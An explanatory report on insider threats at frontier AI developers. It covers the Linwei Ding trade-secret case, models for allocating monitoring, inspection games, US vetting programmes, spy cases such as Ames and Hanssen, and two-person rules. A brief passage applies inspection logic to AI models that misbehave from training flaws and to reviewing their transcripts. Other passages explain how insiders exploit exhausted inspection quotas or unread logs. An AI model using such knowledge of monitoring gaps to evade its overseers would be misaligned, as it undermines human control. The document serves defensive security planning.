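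According to The Wire China, Ding's lawyers said he was planning to start a company, as many Silicon Valley engineers do, and had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the person intends to benefit a foreign government or knows that the theft will do so.

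In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, acquitting him on all seven counts. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which the Department of Justice said he wrote of helping China build world-class computing infrastructure. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that Ding meant to give Chinese officials any secrets or that his colleagues in China had links to the government.

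The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the additional fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000.

Google itself detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but too late to prevent it. Ding had finished the main series of uploads about eight months before he resigned.

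A policy focused on executives would probably not have covered him. One based on access would have covered him only if Google had counted access to technical documents, as well as model weights, as privileged. Limits on how quickly data can leave a network, which Anthropic uses to protect its weights, would have helped little, because two thousand pages over a year is about six pages a day, a tiny amount of data compared with a large model. Checking for confidential files sent to personal accounts would have been more useful, if the checks applied to every engineer who could open those files.

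## Where should a limited amount of monitoring go?

No company has time to review every engineer closely. Its security team has to decide how much attention each person warrants, though it knows only roughly what damage they could do and almost nothing about their intentions. Simple mathematical models can help with this decision, even though nobody knows the values of most of the inputs. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

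### How much monitoring the damage justifies

Let p be the chance that an employee betrays the company in a given year, and L the damage if that happens. Without monitoring, the expected loss from that employee is p × L. If m is the amount of monitoring and k is its effectiveness, the expected loss falls to

p × L × e^(−km)

where e is about 2.718. When k is 1, each unit of monitoring removes about 63% of whatever expected loss remains, so the first unit does far more good than the fifth. Each unit costs c, which includes reviewers' wages and any harm to trust.

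The company should add monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it saved. It reaches that point when the remaining expected loss equals c/k. Solving for m gives

m = ln(pLk/c) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pLk is below c, even the first hour of monitoring costs more than it saves, and the best amount is zero.

The approach comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a paper on how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. One of the two families of curves in the paper has this exponential shape when the information's initial vulnerability is fixed.

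Suppose three employees each have a 0.05% chance of betraying the company in a year, so p is 0.0005. An administrator who can copy the model weights could do $1 billion of damage, a researcher on a single project $50 million, and a recruiter $2 million. L is then 1,000, 50 and 2, in millions of dollars. Let k be 1 and c be 0.01, or $10,000 a unit, which might pay for two hours of a reviewer's time each week.

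| Employee | Expected yearly loss, unmonitored | Best amount of monitoring (m) | Yearly cost of monitoring | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | $500,000 | 3.9 | $39,000 | $10,000 |
| Researcher | $25,000 | 0.9 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Recruiter | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

The administrator could do twenty times as much damage as the researcher but warrants only about four times as much monitoring. Once some monitoring is worthwhile, each doubling of the damage adds the same 0.7 units. Doubling p, the chance of betrayal, has the same effect. Nobody can estimate p well, but a security team whose guess is wrong by a factor of two will set monitoring only 0.7 units too high or too low.

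A shortage of reviewers makes the best distribution of monitoring more unequal. Suppose the company has 100 such administrators, 400 researchers and 1,500 other staff. Giving everyone the best amount would take about 760 units. If the company has only 300, it should spend practically all of them on the administrators, at three units each. This cuts the administrators' monitoring by less than a quarter but leaves the researchers with almost none.

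If monitoring damages trust, it can be best to monitor administrators less than researchers. Suppose closer monitoring drives good administrators to resign, so that a unit of monitoring costs $250,000 for an administrator and still only $10,000 for a researcher. The best level for the administrator then falls from 3.9 units to about 0.7, below the researcher's 0.9. With these numbers, the order reverses only if monitoring costs more than twenty times as much per unit for an administrator as for a researcher, because the administrator could do twenty times the damage. The cost also depends on the kind of monitoring, so the best plan for an administrator could include a lot of log review and no reading of private messages.

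Gordon and Loeb found that, for the curves they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. The same limit holds for the exponential formula. In the example, the researcher's monitoring costs almost exactly 37% of the expected loss and the administrator's about 8%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians have since extended the limit to many other curves, while other researchers have found cases where it fails.

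A frontier developer has better reasons than most firms to spend more than such a calculation suggests. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm cares only about its average losses, and they excluded catastrophic losses, for which that assumption is unrealistic. Much of the damage from a stolen model might also fall on other people. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that adds these outside costs to the firm's own. If a theft would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $950 million, the developer would give the administrator 0.9 units if it counted only its own losses and 3.9 if it counted everyone's.

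### When monitoring barely works

The effectiveness of monitoring, k, matters as much as the damage. If k falls from 1 to 0.05, the best level of monitoring for the administrator rises from 3.9 units to about 18, because each unit achieves much less. That much monitoring costs about $183,000 a year and still leaves an expected loss of $200,000. If k falls to 0.02 or lower, the best level drops to zero, even though the administrator is just as dangerous.

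Gordon and Loeb describe a firm trying to sell one of its businesses. The news can leak through so many employees and contacts that monitoring them all may cost too much, even if the firm wants only mild protection. The same may be true of monitoring administrators who can edit the logs and researchers who carry training methods in their heads.

Limits on access, by contrast, reduce L or p directly. If the company divides the administrator's powers so that one person could do only $50 million of damage, the expected loss falls from $500,000 to $25,000 before any monitoring. Gordon and Loeb also note that, if every employee with access counts as a threat, restricting access reduces the threat itself. Such limits slow down honest work, and the comparison should account for that. But where monitoring is nearly useless, limits on access can still help.

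### Why most alerts are wrong

Monitoring also produces alerts about innocent people. If two of a company's 2,000 employees are real threats, the base rate, or the share of the group that is a threat, is 0.1%. A screening test that catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of loyal staff will flag, on average, 1.8 of the two threats and about 20 of the 1,998 other employees. Only about 8% of those roughly 22 flags will be correct.

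The result surprises people because a test with rates of 90% and 1% sounds excellent. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for attacks, including attacks by insiders. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even software that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be genuine.

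Axelsson drew on research in power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. So a company that adds a sensitive test can miss threats it would otherwise have caught, because the people who receive the alerts stop reading them carefully. Repeating the test makes this worse. If the company in the example ran its test every month, and the errors were independent, it would flag loyal staff about 240 times a year.

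Testing only the 100 most privileged people cuts false alarms to about one per round. Whether each alert is also more likely to be correct depends on whether threats are more common among those 100 people than among everyone else.

| Who takes the test | Average number of threats among them | Threats flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 staff | 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
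| 100 most privileged, if threats are no commoner among them | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |
| 100 most privileged, if one of the two threats is among them | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 48% |

If privileged people are no more likely to be threats than anyone else, testing only them produces flags that are just as unreliable as those from testing everyone, and it misses about 95% of the threats. If one of the two threats is in the privileged group, nearly half the flags are correct, but the other threat is never tested. Fraud and sabotage cases suggest that privileged insiders do offend more often, but the cases don't show how much more.

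The same test may also wrongly flag privileged staff more often. Software that looks for unusual behaviour will often find it in administrators, who repair servers at 3 a.m. and move large files for good reasons. If it wrongly flagged 5% of loyal administrators instead of 1%, the share of flags that were correct in the most favourable row would fall from 48% to 15%.

An alert that is probably wrong can still be worth following up. An 8% chance that someone is about to do $1 billion of damage easily justifies a quiet look at the relevant logs. It doesn't justify suspending that person, since about eleven in twelve people suspended on that basis would be innocent. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to about 89%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests treat night work as suspicious, for example, they will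 both flag an innocent administrator who works at night. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the system useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

A company could also check everyone, but check some people more often. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* examines how to find one offender through random checks that can select the same person more than once. Checking people in proportion to their risk takes as many checks, on average, as ignoring risk altogether, because the same high-risk but innocent people are checked repeatedly. The best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so someone nine times as likely to be the offender is checked three times as often.

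Suppose one of the 2,000 employees is a thief, and each of the 100 most privileged is nine times as likely as anyone else to be the thief. Random checks that ignore risk find the thief after 2,000 checks on average, and random checks weighted by the square root of each person's risk take about 1,730. If the company instead works down a list from the riskiest person to the least risky, checking each person once and always recognising a thief, it needs only about 730. An employer has such a list, unlike a police officer at an airport. Press adds that the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible when a check can miss the offender, because even someone with a list must then check people again. His calculation minimises the number of checks and ignores how much damage each person could do, which would be a separate reason to start with the most privileged employees.

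### When insiders respond to the inspector

The allocation formula assumes that the chance of betrayal does not depend on where monitoring goes. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" when the danger comes from a rational opponent. For example, a driver deciding whether to speed thinks about where the police might be, and the police think about where drivers are likely to speed. Mathematicians began to study such situations in the 1960s while working on arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*).

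In the simplest inspection game, an insider decides whether to steal and the company decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. The insider gains b from an undetected theft and suffers a penalty f if caught. An inspection costs the company s and always stops the theft, while a theft without an inspection does damage L. If the company always inspected, the insider would not steal and the inspections would waste money. If it never inspected, the insider would steal. Both therefore have to be unpredictable.

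In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the company inspects with probability q, a theft brings the insider (1 − q) × b − q × f on average. That is zero when

q = b / (b + f).

If the insider steals with probability v, the company expects to lose v × L by not inspecting and s by inspecting. These are equal when

v = s / L.

Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $1 million for the model weights, and the engineer would consider prison and a ruined career as bad as losing $9 million. The company inspects 10% of the time, whether the potential damage is $50 million or $1 billion. If an inspection costs $10,000, the engineer steals 0.02% of the time at the lower damage figure and 0.001% at the higher one, knowing that even a slight suspicion would then make an inspection worthwhile. But if the buyer raises the offer to $3 million, the inspection rate rises to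 25%.

In this game, greater temptation raises the inspection rate, but greater damage alone doesn't. Doubling the penalty would cut the inspection rate to about 5% and leave the rate of theft unchanged, which is Tsebelis's best-known conclusion. This happens because each side chooses according to its own payoffs, so its opponent must adjust to keep it indifferent between its options.

Some versions of the game don't separate how damaging a crime is from how tempting it is. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes one in which the offender's gain is also the inspector's loss, so a more damaging crime is always more tempting. This fits embezzlement well but AI theft less well, because an engineer might sell something for $1 million that does $1 billion of damage.

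Their version also allows for inspections that miss a theft. If inspections catch only half of thefts, the company has to inspect twice as often to deter the same insider. With a $1 million gain and a $9 million penalty, inspections that catch fewer than 10% of thefts cannot deter the engineer even if the company inspects constantly, so it would again have to limit access.

Ranking staff by temptation would produce a different list from ranking them by power. Administrators who can copy the weights would often be near the top of both, because foreign states will pay more for weights than for routine information such as meeting calendars. But a founder with billions of dollars in company shares has a lot to lose, which makes f large and lowers the inspection rate. A short-term contractor may have much less to lose, so if both would gain the same from a theft, the game's solution is to inspect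 the contractor more closely.

### Announcing the inspections

The company can do better if it publicly commits to an inspection rate and the staff believe it. Suppose it announces that it will inspect at random slightly more than 10% of the time. The engineer in the example now expects to lose by stealing, so the thefts stop, while the company pays for almost the same number of inspections as before.

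*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and an insider who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, an approach game theorists call "inspector leadership", the insider obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain and breaks them once the last one is gone. Von Stengel credits the mathematician Michael Maschler with an earlier version from 1966.

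An inspector with a limited number of inspections should keep some in reserve, because an inspection already used cannot deter anyone later. Suppose a company has three inspections for twelve months, and the penalty for theft is nine times the gain. Von Stengel's formula then gives a probability of only about 9% for inspecting in the first month, which is enough to deter a theft. Spreading the inspections evenly would make it 25%. A security team with a yearly quota should also avoid letting staff find out that the quota is used up.

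The hard part of announcing inspections is convincing staff that they will happen. If the inspections work, they find nothing, and after two quiet years a finance director may reasonably ask why the company is still paying for them. Staff who expect the budget to be cut will not be deterred. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that triggers an inspection with a probability the other side can verify. A company could approximate this by fixing the budget in advance, having a computer pick the dates at random, and asking someone outside the security team to confirm that the inspections took place.

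The damage a theft could do matters again when the company is unsure how tempted its staff are. If it thinks a buyer would offer $1 million and the real offer is $3 million, a 10% inspection rate won't deter the theft, and the company will lose whatever the thief could take. It should therefore inspect much more often than the estimated minimum where a mistake would cost $1 billion, but can stay closer to that minimum where the loss would be $2 million.

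A field experiment in Brazil suggests that officials respond to a higher risk of inspection. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) examines a randomised policy that temporarily raised the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points for some local governments. In those governments, the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. This is a large effect, but procurement fraud is a repeated crime with a steady profit, and someone planning a single theft of model weights may respond differently.

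### Insiders the game does not fit

Some insiders, such as spies devoted to a cause and saboteurs who want revenge, don't weigh a bribe against a prison sentence. For someone who values the cause as much as their freedom, b equals f and the company would have to inspect half the time to deter them. For someone who doesn't mind prison at all, f is close to zero and no amount of random inspection will work. Monitoring can still catch such people, and is worth having if it stops the theft in time. But the company should base the amount of monitoring on the damage they could do, as in the allocation formula.

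In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' main model, people copy those who do better instead of calculating their own best choice, so crime spreads when criminals seem to prosper. The model may describe engineers who see colleagues skip security rules without consequences, but it describes espionage poorly, because a spy's success is hidden from the people who might copy it.

AI models fit the game even less well. A developer can retrain a model or stop using it, but nobody knows whether the model would take either into account as a penalty, so there is no obvious value for f. A model may also do something harmful because of a flaw in its training, without anything like a decision to accept a risk.

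Random inspection is also more likely to catch a flaw that recurs across many copies of a model than a single act by a person. If a person steals once, inspecting a random 10% of activity misses the theft nine times out of ten. If a flaw makes a model misbehave in 50 separate tasks, and reviewers read a random 10% of its transcripts, the chance that they read none of the bad ones is about 0.5%. Reviewers would still have to recognise the misbehaviour, and one harmful action might do serious damage before anyone read the transcript.

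## What have insider-threat programmes achieved elsewhere?

A calculation can show where to monitor, but not whether anyone will act on the results. The US government has decades of experience with both problems. It runs several programmes that check people more closely the more access they have, and its own inspectors have published frank accounts of the worst failures.

### Clearances and continuous vetting

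A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information. Roughly four million people in the United States hold one or are eligible to, including many who work for contractors. The three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) reflect how much damage a disclosure could do, and some programmes require further approval.

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a top secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then weigh the results against 13 guidelines. They judge the person as a whole, so a large debt counts against someone but doesn't necessarily disqualify them. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions.

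For many years, investigators repeated background checks about every five years for top secret clearances and every ten for secret ones. An arrest a year after a secret-level check could go unnoticed for nine years unless somebody reported it. Continuous vetting replaces this timetable with automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. An analyst confirms that an alert concerns the right person before an adjudicator considers it. The searches can find an arrest or a bankruptcy quickly, but they can't find a grudge or a bag of cash in a wardrobe, because neither leaves a record.

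People who lose a clearance normally receive written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and can reply and appeal within the government. Contractors' employees can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, outside bodies have had very little power to question whether a clearance decision was right.

### Monitoring on classified networks

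In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat programme. It covers anyone with access to those networks, from clerks to senior officials.

Each agency's programme combines information that separate offices used to hold, such as network logs, security violations, personnel files and counterintelligence reports. The National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, writes the minimum standards and assesses how well agencies meet them. An agency's insider-threat team usually passes a worrying case to the security office, to managers or to the FBI, who decide what to do. The order creates no separate appeal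 process. Employees can challenge a lost clearance or a dismissal through the usual procedures, but they may never learn that a team examined them and found nothing.

### Nuclear weapons and power plants

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who handle or guard nuclear weapons or help control their use. It works alongside the rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. A certifying official, often the unit's commander, reviews each person's security and medical records and interviews them before they start. After that, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that might make the person less reliable, and they must report their own problems too, including a new prescription or a family crisis.

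The certifying official can suspend someone immediately without proving misconduct. Many suspensions are brief and carry no blame, for example while someone takes a medicine that causes drowsiness. For a permanent removal, the person receives written reasons, a more senior official reviews the decision, and the person can later apply for reinstatement.

At civilian nuclear power plants, the operating company decides who may enter protected areas without an escort, under rules set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rules it adopted in 2009 require checks on identity, past jobs, credit and criminal history, a psychological assessment, and drug testing. Everyone with unescorted access also learns to notice worrying changes in colleagues and must report them, which is called "behavioural observation". Anyone who loses access can ask for the reasons and for an independent review within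 the company.

Those rules come close to monitoring by privilege. Companies must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years for most workers, but at least every three for people who know the plant's defence plans, run its critical computers or decide who else gets in. An AI developer could likewise check its administrators, and the managers who approve access to model weights, more often than other staff.

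Behavioural observation depends on colleagues who are willing to report each other. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the case of Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Between 2002 and 2008 he worked at five American nuclear plants with unescorted access, though not to their vital areas. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none reported him.

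### Aldrich Ames and the unexplained money

Aldrich Ames headed the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations when he began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. He later admitted giving it information on more than a hundred cases. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, examines why the CIA took almost nine years to catch him.

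His spending was the clearest warning sign. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, while his take-home pay was $336,164. In 1989 he bought a $540,000 house in cash. That November, a colleague who knew that his wife's family wasn't wealthy reported him to the CIA's counterintelligence centre.

The centre had one investigator for such cases. By January 1990 he had found three large cash transactions, but he left for a two-month training course and nobody took over. When he returned, the centre sent him abroad to follow other leads. He had also recently spent a year investigating another officer who lived beyond his salary, and found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. That probably made Ames's story about rich in-laws more believable to him.

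In 1991 the CIA carried out a new background investigation of Aldrich Ames. Co-workers told investigators that he left his safe open and lived far above his salary, and one said he wouldn't be surprised to learn that Ames was a spy. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence implications. The results went to the Office of Security on the day of Ames's polygraph test, so the examiner didn't have them. Ames reacted suspiciously to a question about foreign contacts, the examiner stopped the test, and four days later a different examiner passed him. He had also passed in 1986, after explaining away a similar reaction. Passing again made the investigators less suspicious of him.

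In 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team obtained Ames's bank records and matched his deposits, some of them seven years old, to his meetings with a Soviet official. The committee blamed a culture in which an officer who had completed training and an overseas posting became a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned. Ames was also able to carry bags of documents out of headquarters because the CIA had stopped random searches that its staff found inconvenient.

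Firing a risky insider ends his access, but he can still reveal what he already knows. In an earlier case, the CIA abruptly fired Edward Lee Howard, whom it was preparing for a post in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test in 1983. Howard knew the details of operations there, and in revenge he betrayed several of them to the KGB.

### Robert Hanssen and the unread logs

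Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, mostly while working in the part of the FBI responsible for catching Soviet spies. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003), he never took a polygraph or filled in a detailed financial disclosure in 25 years at the FBI. The FBI reinvestigated him once, 20 years after he joined. The investigators could not see his personnel file or credit reports, and they didn't interview him.

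The FBI's computer logs recorded Hanssen repeatedly searching its case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. He would have struggled to explain those searches, but the FBI reviewed its logs only after someone had made an allegation. A developer that keeps complete records of access to its model weights would have the same problem if it reviewed them only once it had a suspect.

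The FBI also failed to act on other warning signs. Hanssen broke into other people's computers and then reported it himself, as if he had been exposing a security flaw. When technicians found a password-cracking program on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. The FBI believed him both times, and nobody put the printer incident in his file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the warning, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on.

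Meanwhile the FBI spent years pursuing a CIA officer whom it later exonerated. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, when it received information naming him as the spy. His case supports closer monitoring of people with broad access, since he was monitored less than his counterparts at other agencies. But it also shows that confident investigators can do a lot of harm to the wrong person.

Hanssen told the inspectors that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of being caught was very great, and that financial disclosure would have deterred him most. A convicted spy's account of his own motives deserves some doubt, but Hanssen's behaviour fits what he said. He broke off contact in 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA were beginning a new search for a spy, although the Soviet Union was also collapsing at the time.

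The inspectors made 21 recommendations, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) followed up on them. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reports that the inspectors credited the FBI with a new unit to look for spies in its ranks, but found that it had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its employees.

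### Bruce Ivins and the medical forms

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI later blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no jury heard the evidence.

The Justice Department closed the anthrax case in February 2010 after concluding that Ivins had acted alone (National Research Council, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*, 2011). The council's committee decided that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee thought investigators had overstated the scientific evidence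 but did not contradict their conclusion.

A federal judge authorised a separate study of Ivins's mental health, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case*. Lawfare quotes its conclusion that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from a clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens. The Associated Press reports in *Panel* that he kept both because he left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms and background investigators didn't follow up the clues he did give. They could have asked for the records, since he had signed several waivers of medical privacy.

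The panel was not fully independent. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a critical blog post, objects that the panel's chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had been a consultant to the FBI's investigation. The post agrees that the question marks Ivins wrote beside some questions on a 1987 form should have raised concern, but finds it funny that the panel was examining them in this context so much later. Such details are easier to read as warnings once the FBI has named a culprit.

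Even if Ivins was innocent, the laboratory let him work with anthrax based on a form he filled in himself. A developer should check important answers against another source. It should be more careful about adopting the panel's view of what disqualifies someone, because most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and staff who expect to lose their jobs for getting treatment have a reason to hide it or avoid it.

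If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, looking for foreign loyalties wouldn't have found him. Bunn and Sagan think he probably wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, without meaning to kill many people. An expert panel instead thought he wanted revenge and redemption after others had questioned that work, according to Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*.

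### Why warnings go nowhere

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and nuclear sites and drew ten lessons for managers, several of them about misplaced trust. Casinos and diamond mines expect some of their staff to steal, while organisations that consider their staff a carefully chosen elite tend to believe they have no traitors. Bunn and Sagan warn managers against holding that belief, relying on background checks, or assuming that insiders always act alone. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, for example, plotted together to kill her in 1984.

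They also doubt that colleagues will act on even glaring warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombers in front of his superiors for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the army was short of officers like him, and he was about to move to another base. The CIA also passed Ames from one office to the next, and the records that went with him seldom mentioned his drinking and poor work.

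Rules and equipment fail in equally ordinary ways. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had stopped checking alarms. Years earlier, managers at the same site had warned guards about mock attacks up to three weeks in advance, which helped the security contractor earn $2.2 million in bonuses. Bunn and Sagan conclude that managers shouldn't depend on any single protection or assume that staff follow the rules.

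The guide's other lessons include taking workplace grievances seriously, guarding against carelessness as well as malice, and planning for what happens after a theft or an attack. Grievances can be cheap to address, through a complaints procedure that works or by dealing with a bullying manager. Insiders also study the defences and learn where they are weak, so Bunn and Sagan want especially strong monitoring of the people who know most about those defences. At an AI developer, those people would include the security team and the engineers who build its monitoring software.

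### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

After Ames's arrest, FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's top leaders refused, largely because they feared accusing innocent staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) suggests that this fear was reasonable. Its committee imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. An examiner can make such a test easier or harder to fail.

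| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict about false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the suspicious setting, only about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. The stricter setting would raise this to about one in 20, but most of the spies would pass and keep their jobs. The committee judged this choice unacceptable for screening staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. It advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failure as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for punishment.

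Real screening may be less accurate than the hypothetical test. In almost all the studies the committee reviewed, examiners asked about a specific event, usually a mock crime, whereas in screening they ask vague questions about a whole career. Trained spies may also learn to control their reactions.

The Energy Department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the suspicious setting in the table, cutting 20,000 tests to 2,500 would reduce the number of innocent people who fail from about 3,200 to 400. The earlier base-rate arithmetic implies that a failed test would be stronger evidence of spying only if spies were more common in the jobs still screened.

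The committee did think that polygraphs probably deter some people and lead others to confess, because employees believe the tests work. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a test the following year. But he passed that test, and said passing gave him confidence.

### Evidence of success

Some programmes remove many people. From 1975 to 1990, the Personnel Reliability Program disqualified between 2.5% and 5% of its certified members each year, so commanders were willing to use their power. The removal rate doesn't measure how many of those people would have done anything dangerous with a weapon, because officials can remove someone for drinking or a medical problem as well as for disloyalty.

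Investigators also caught several spies in the 1990s, after the FBI assigned far more people to the task and began working more closely with the CIA. The best case for routine screening is probably Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who showed signs of deception in a routine polygraph in 1995. The FBI investigated and arrested him the next year. He had been spying for about two years, compared with almost nine for Ames. We can't tell from one early catch how many spies passed the same test, but it shows that a weak signal can be valuable when somebody investigates it.

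Government audits mostly measure whether an agency has put the required controls in place. At the FBI, for example, inspectors found that a log existed but nobody read it. Such findings cannot show whether espionage has become rarer. Nobody has publicly measured how many thefts, leaks or attacks continuous vetting, Executive Order 13587 or behavioural observation has prevented. A year without a known spy may mean that a programme deterred everyone, that nobody was tempted, or that a spy has gone undetected. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, finds progress against some kinds of insider threat but significant gaps in others.

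Realistic tests would help, but Bunn and Sagan point out that they are very hard to run at nuclear sites. A convincing mock theft could get someone shot, and staff who know about a test in advance don't behave normally. An AI developer could test itself more safely by asking a trusted administrator to search the security team's files for his own name, or to copy a set of fake model weights, and timing how long it takes for anyone to ask him why.

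## Can two-person rules replace watching people?

The FBI's logs recorded Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody read them in time. Under a two-person rule, a second person reviews a sensitive action before it happens instead of afterwards. For example, an authorised person who wants to copy a model's weights cannot do so until another authorised person agrees.

The second person must be able to recognise a wrong request. A guard who holds the second key to a server room can stop an administrator from going in alone. But if the guard can't tell a repair from a theft, the administrator can steal while the guard watches. An approver needs much of the requester's expertise, a clear view of what the requester wants to do, and the freedom to refuse.

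Dale Meyerrose, an expert quoted in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*, dates the two-person rule to the first nuclear weapons. The security expert Schneier recalls in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the US Navy extended it to cryptographic keys after John Walker sold some to the Soviet Union. Banks use a version called dual control, in which one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. Software companies use code review, in which a second engineer must read and approve a change before it joins the main program.

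A two-person rule applies to an act, no matter who attempts it. A chief executive who wants a copy of the weights needs a second signature, just as a new recruit does. The company doesn't have to estimate anyone's loyalty or look at anyone's bank statements, and it accuses nobody by asking for a signature. Privileged staff will need signatures more often, but only because they do more of the sensitive work.

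### Why the second person has to look

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is disloyal. If a company picks two people at random and their loyalties are unrelated, both will be disloyal about once in a million pairs.

That figure is reassuring only if loyal approvers examine every request. If they approve without looking 30% of the time and otherwise always spot a theft, a disloyal requester will succeed about three times in ten. About 300 pairs in a million would then let a disloyal requester through, instead of one.

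Nearly all the remaining risk comes from careless approvers. If every approver were loyal, the thief's chance of success would fall only from 30.07% to 30%. Cutting careless approvals from 30% to 3% would remove about nine-tenths of the risk.

A thief can also try more than once. If a refusal has no consequences and the requester can ask someone else, three attempts will succeed about two times in three. A thief who can choose the approver, and knows which colleague never reads the requests, will hardly ever fail. So the company should assign approvers itself and tell the security team about suspicious refusals. A third signature would cut the thief's chance on a single attempt to about 9%, but only if the two approvers' carelessness were independent. People who know somebody else is checking may check less carefully.

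A company can measure how often approvers are careless by sending them fake requests that they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

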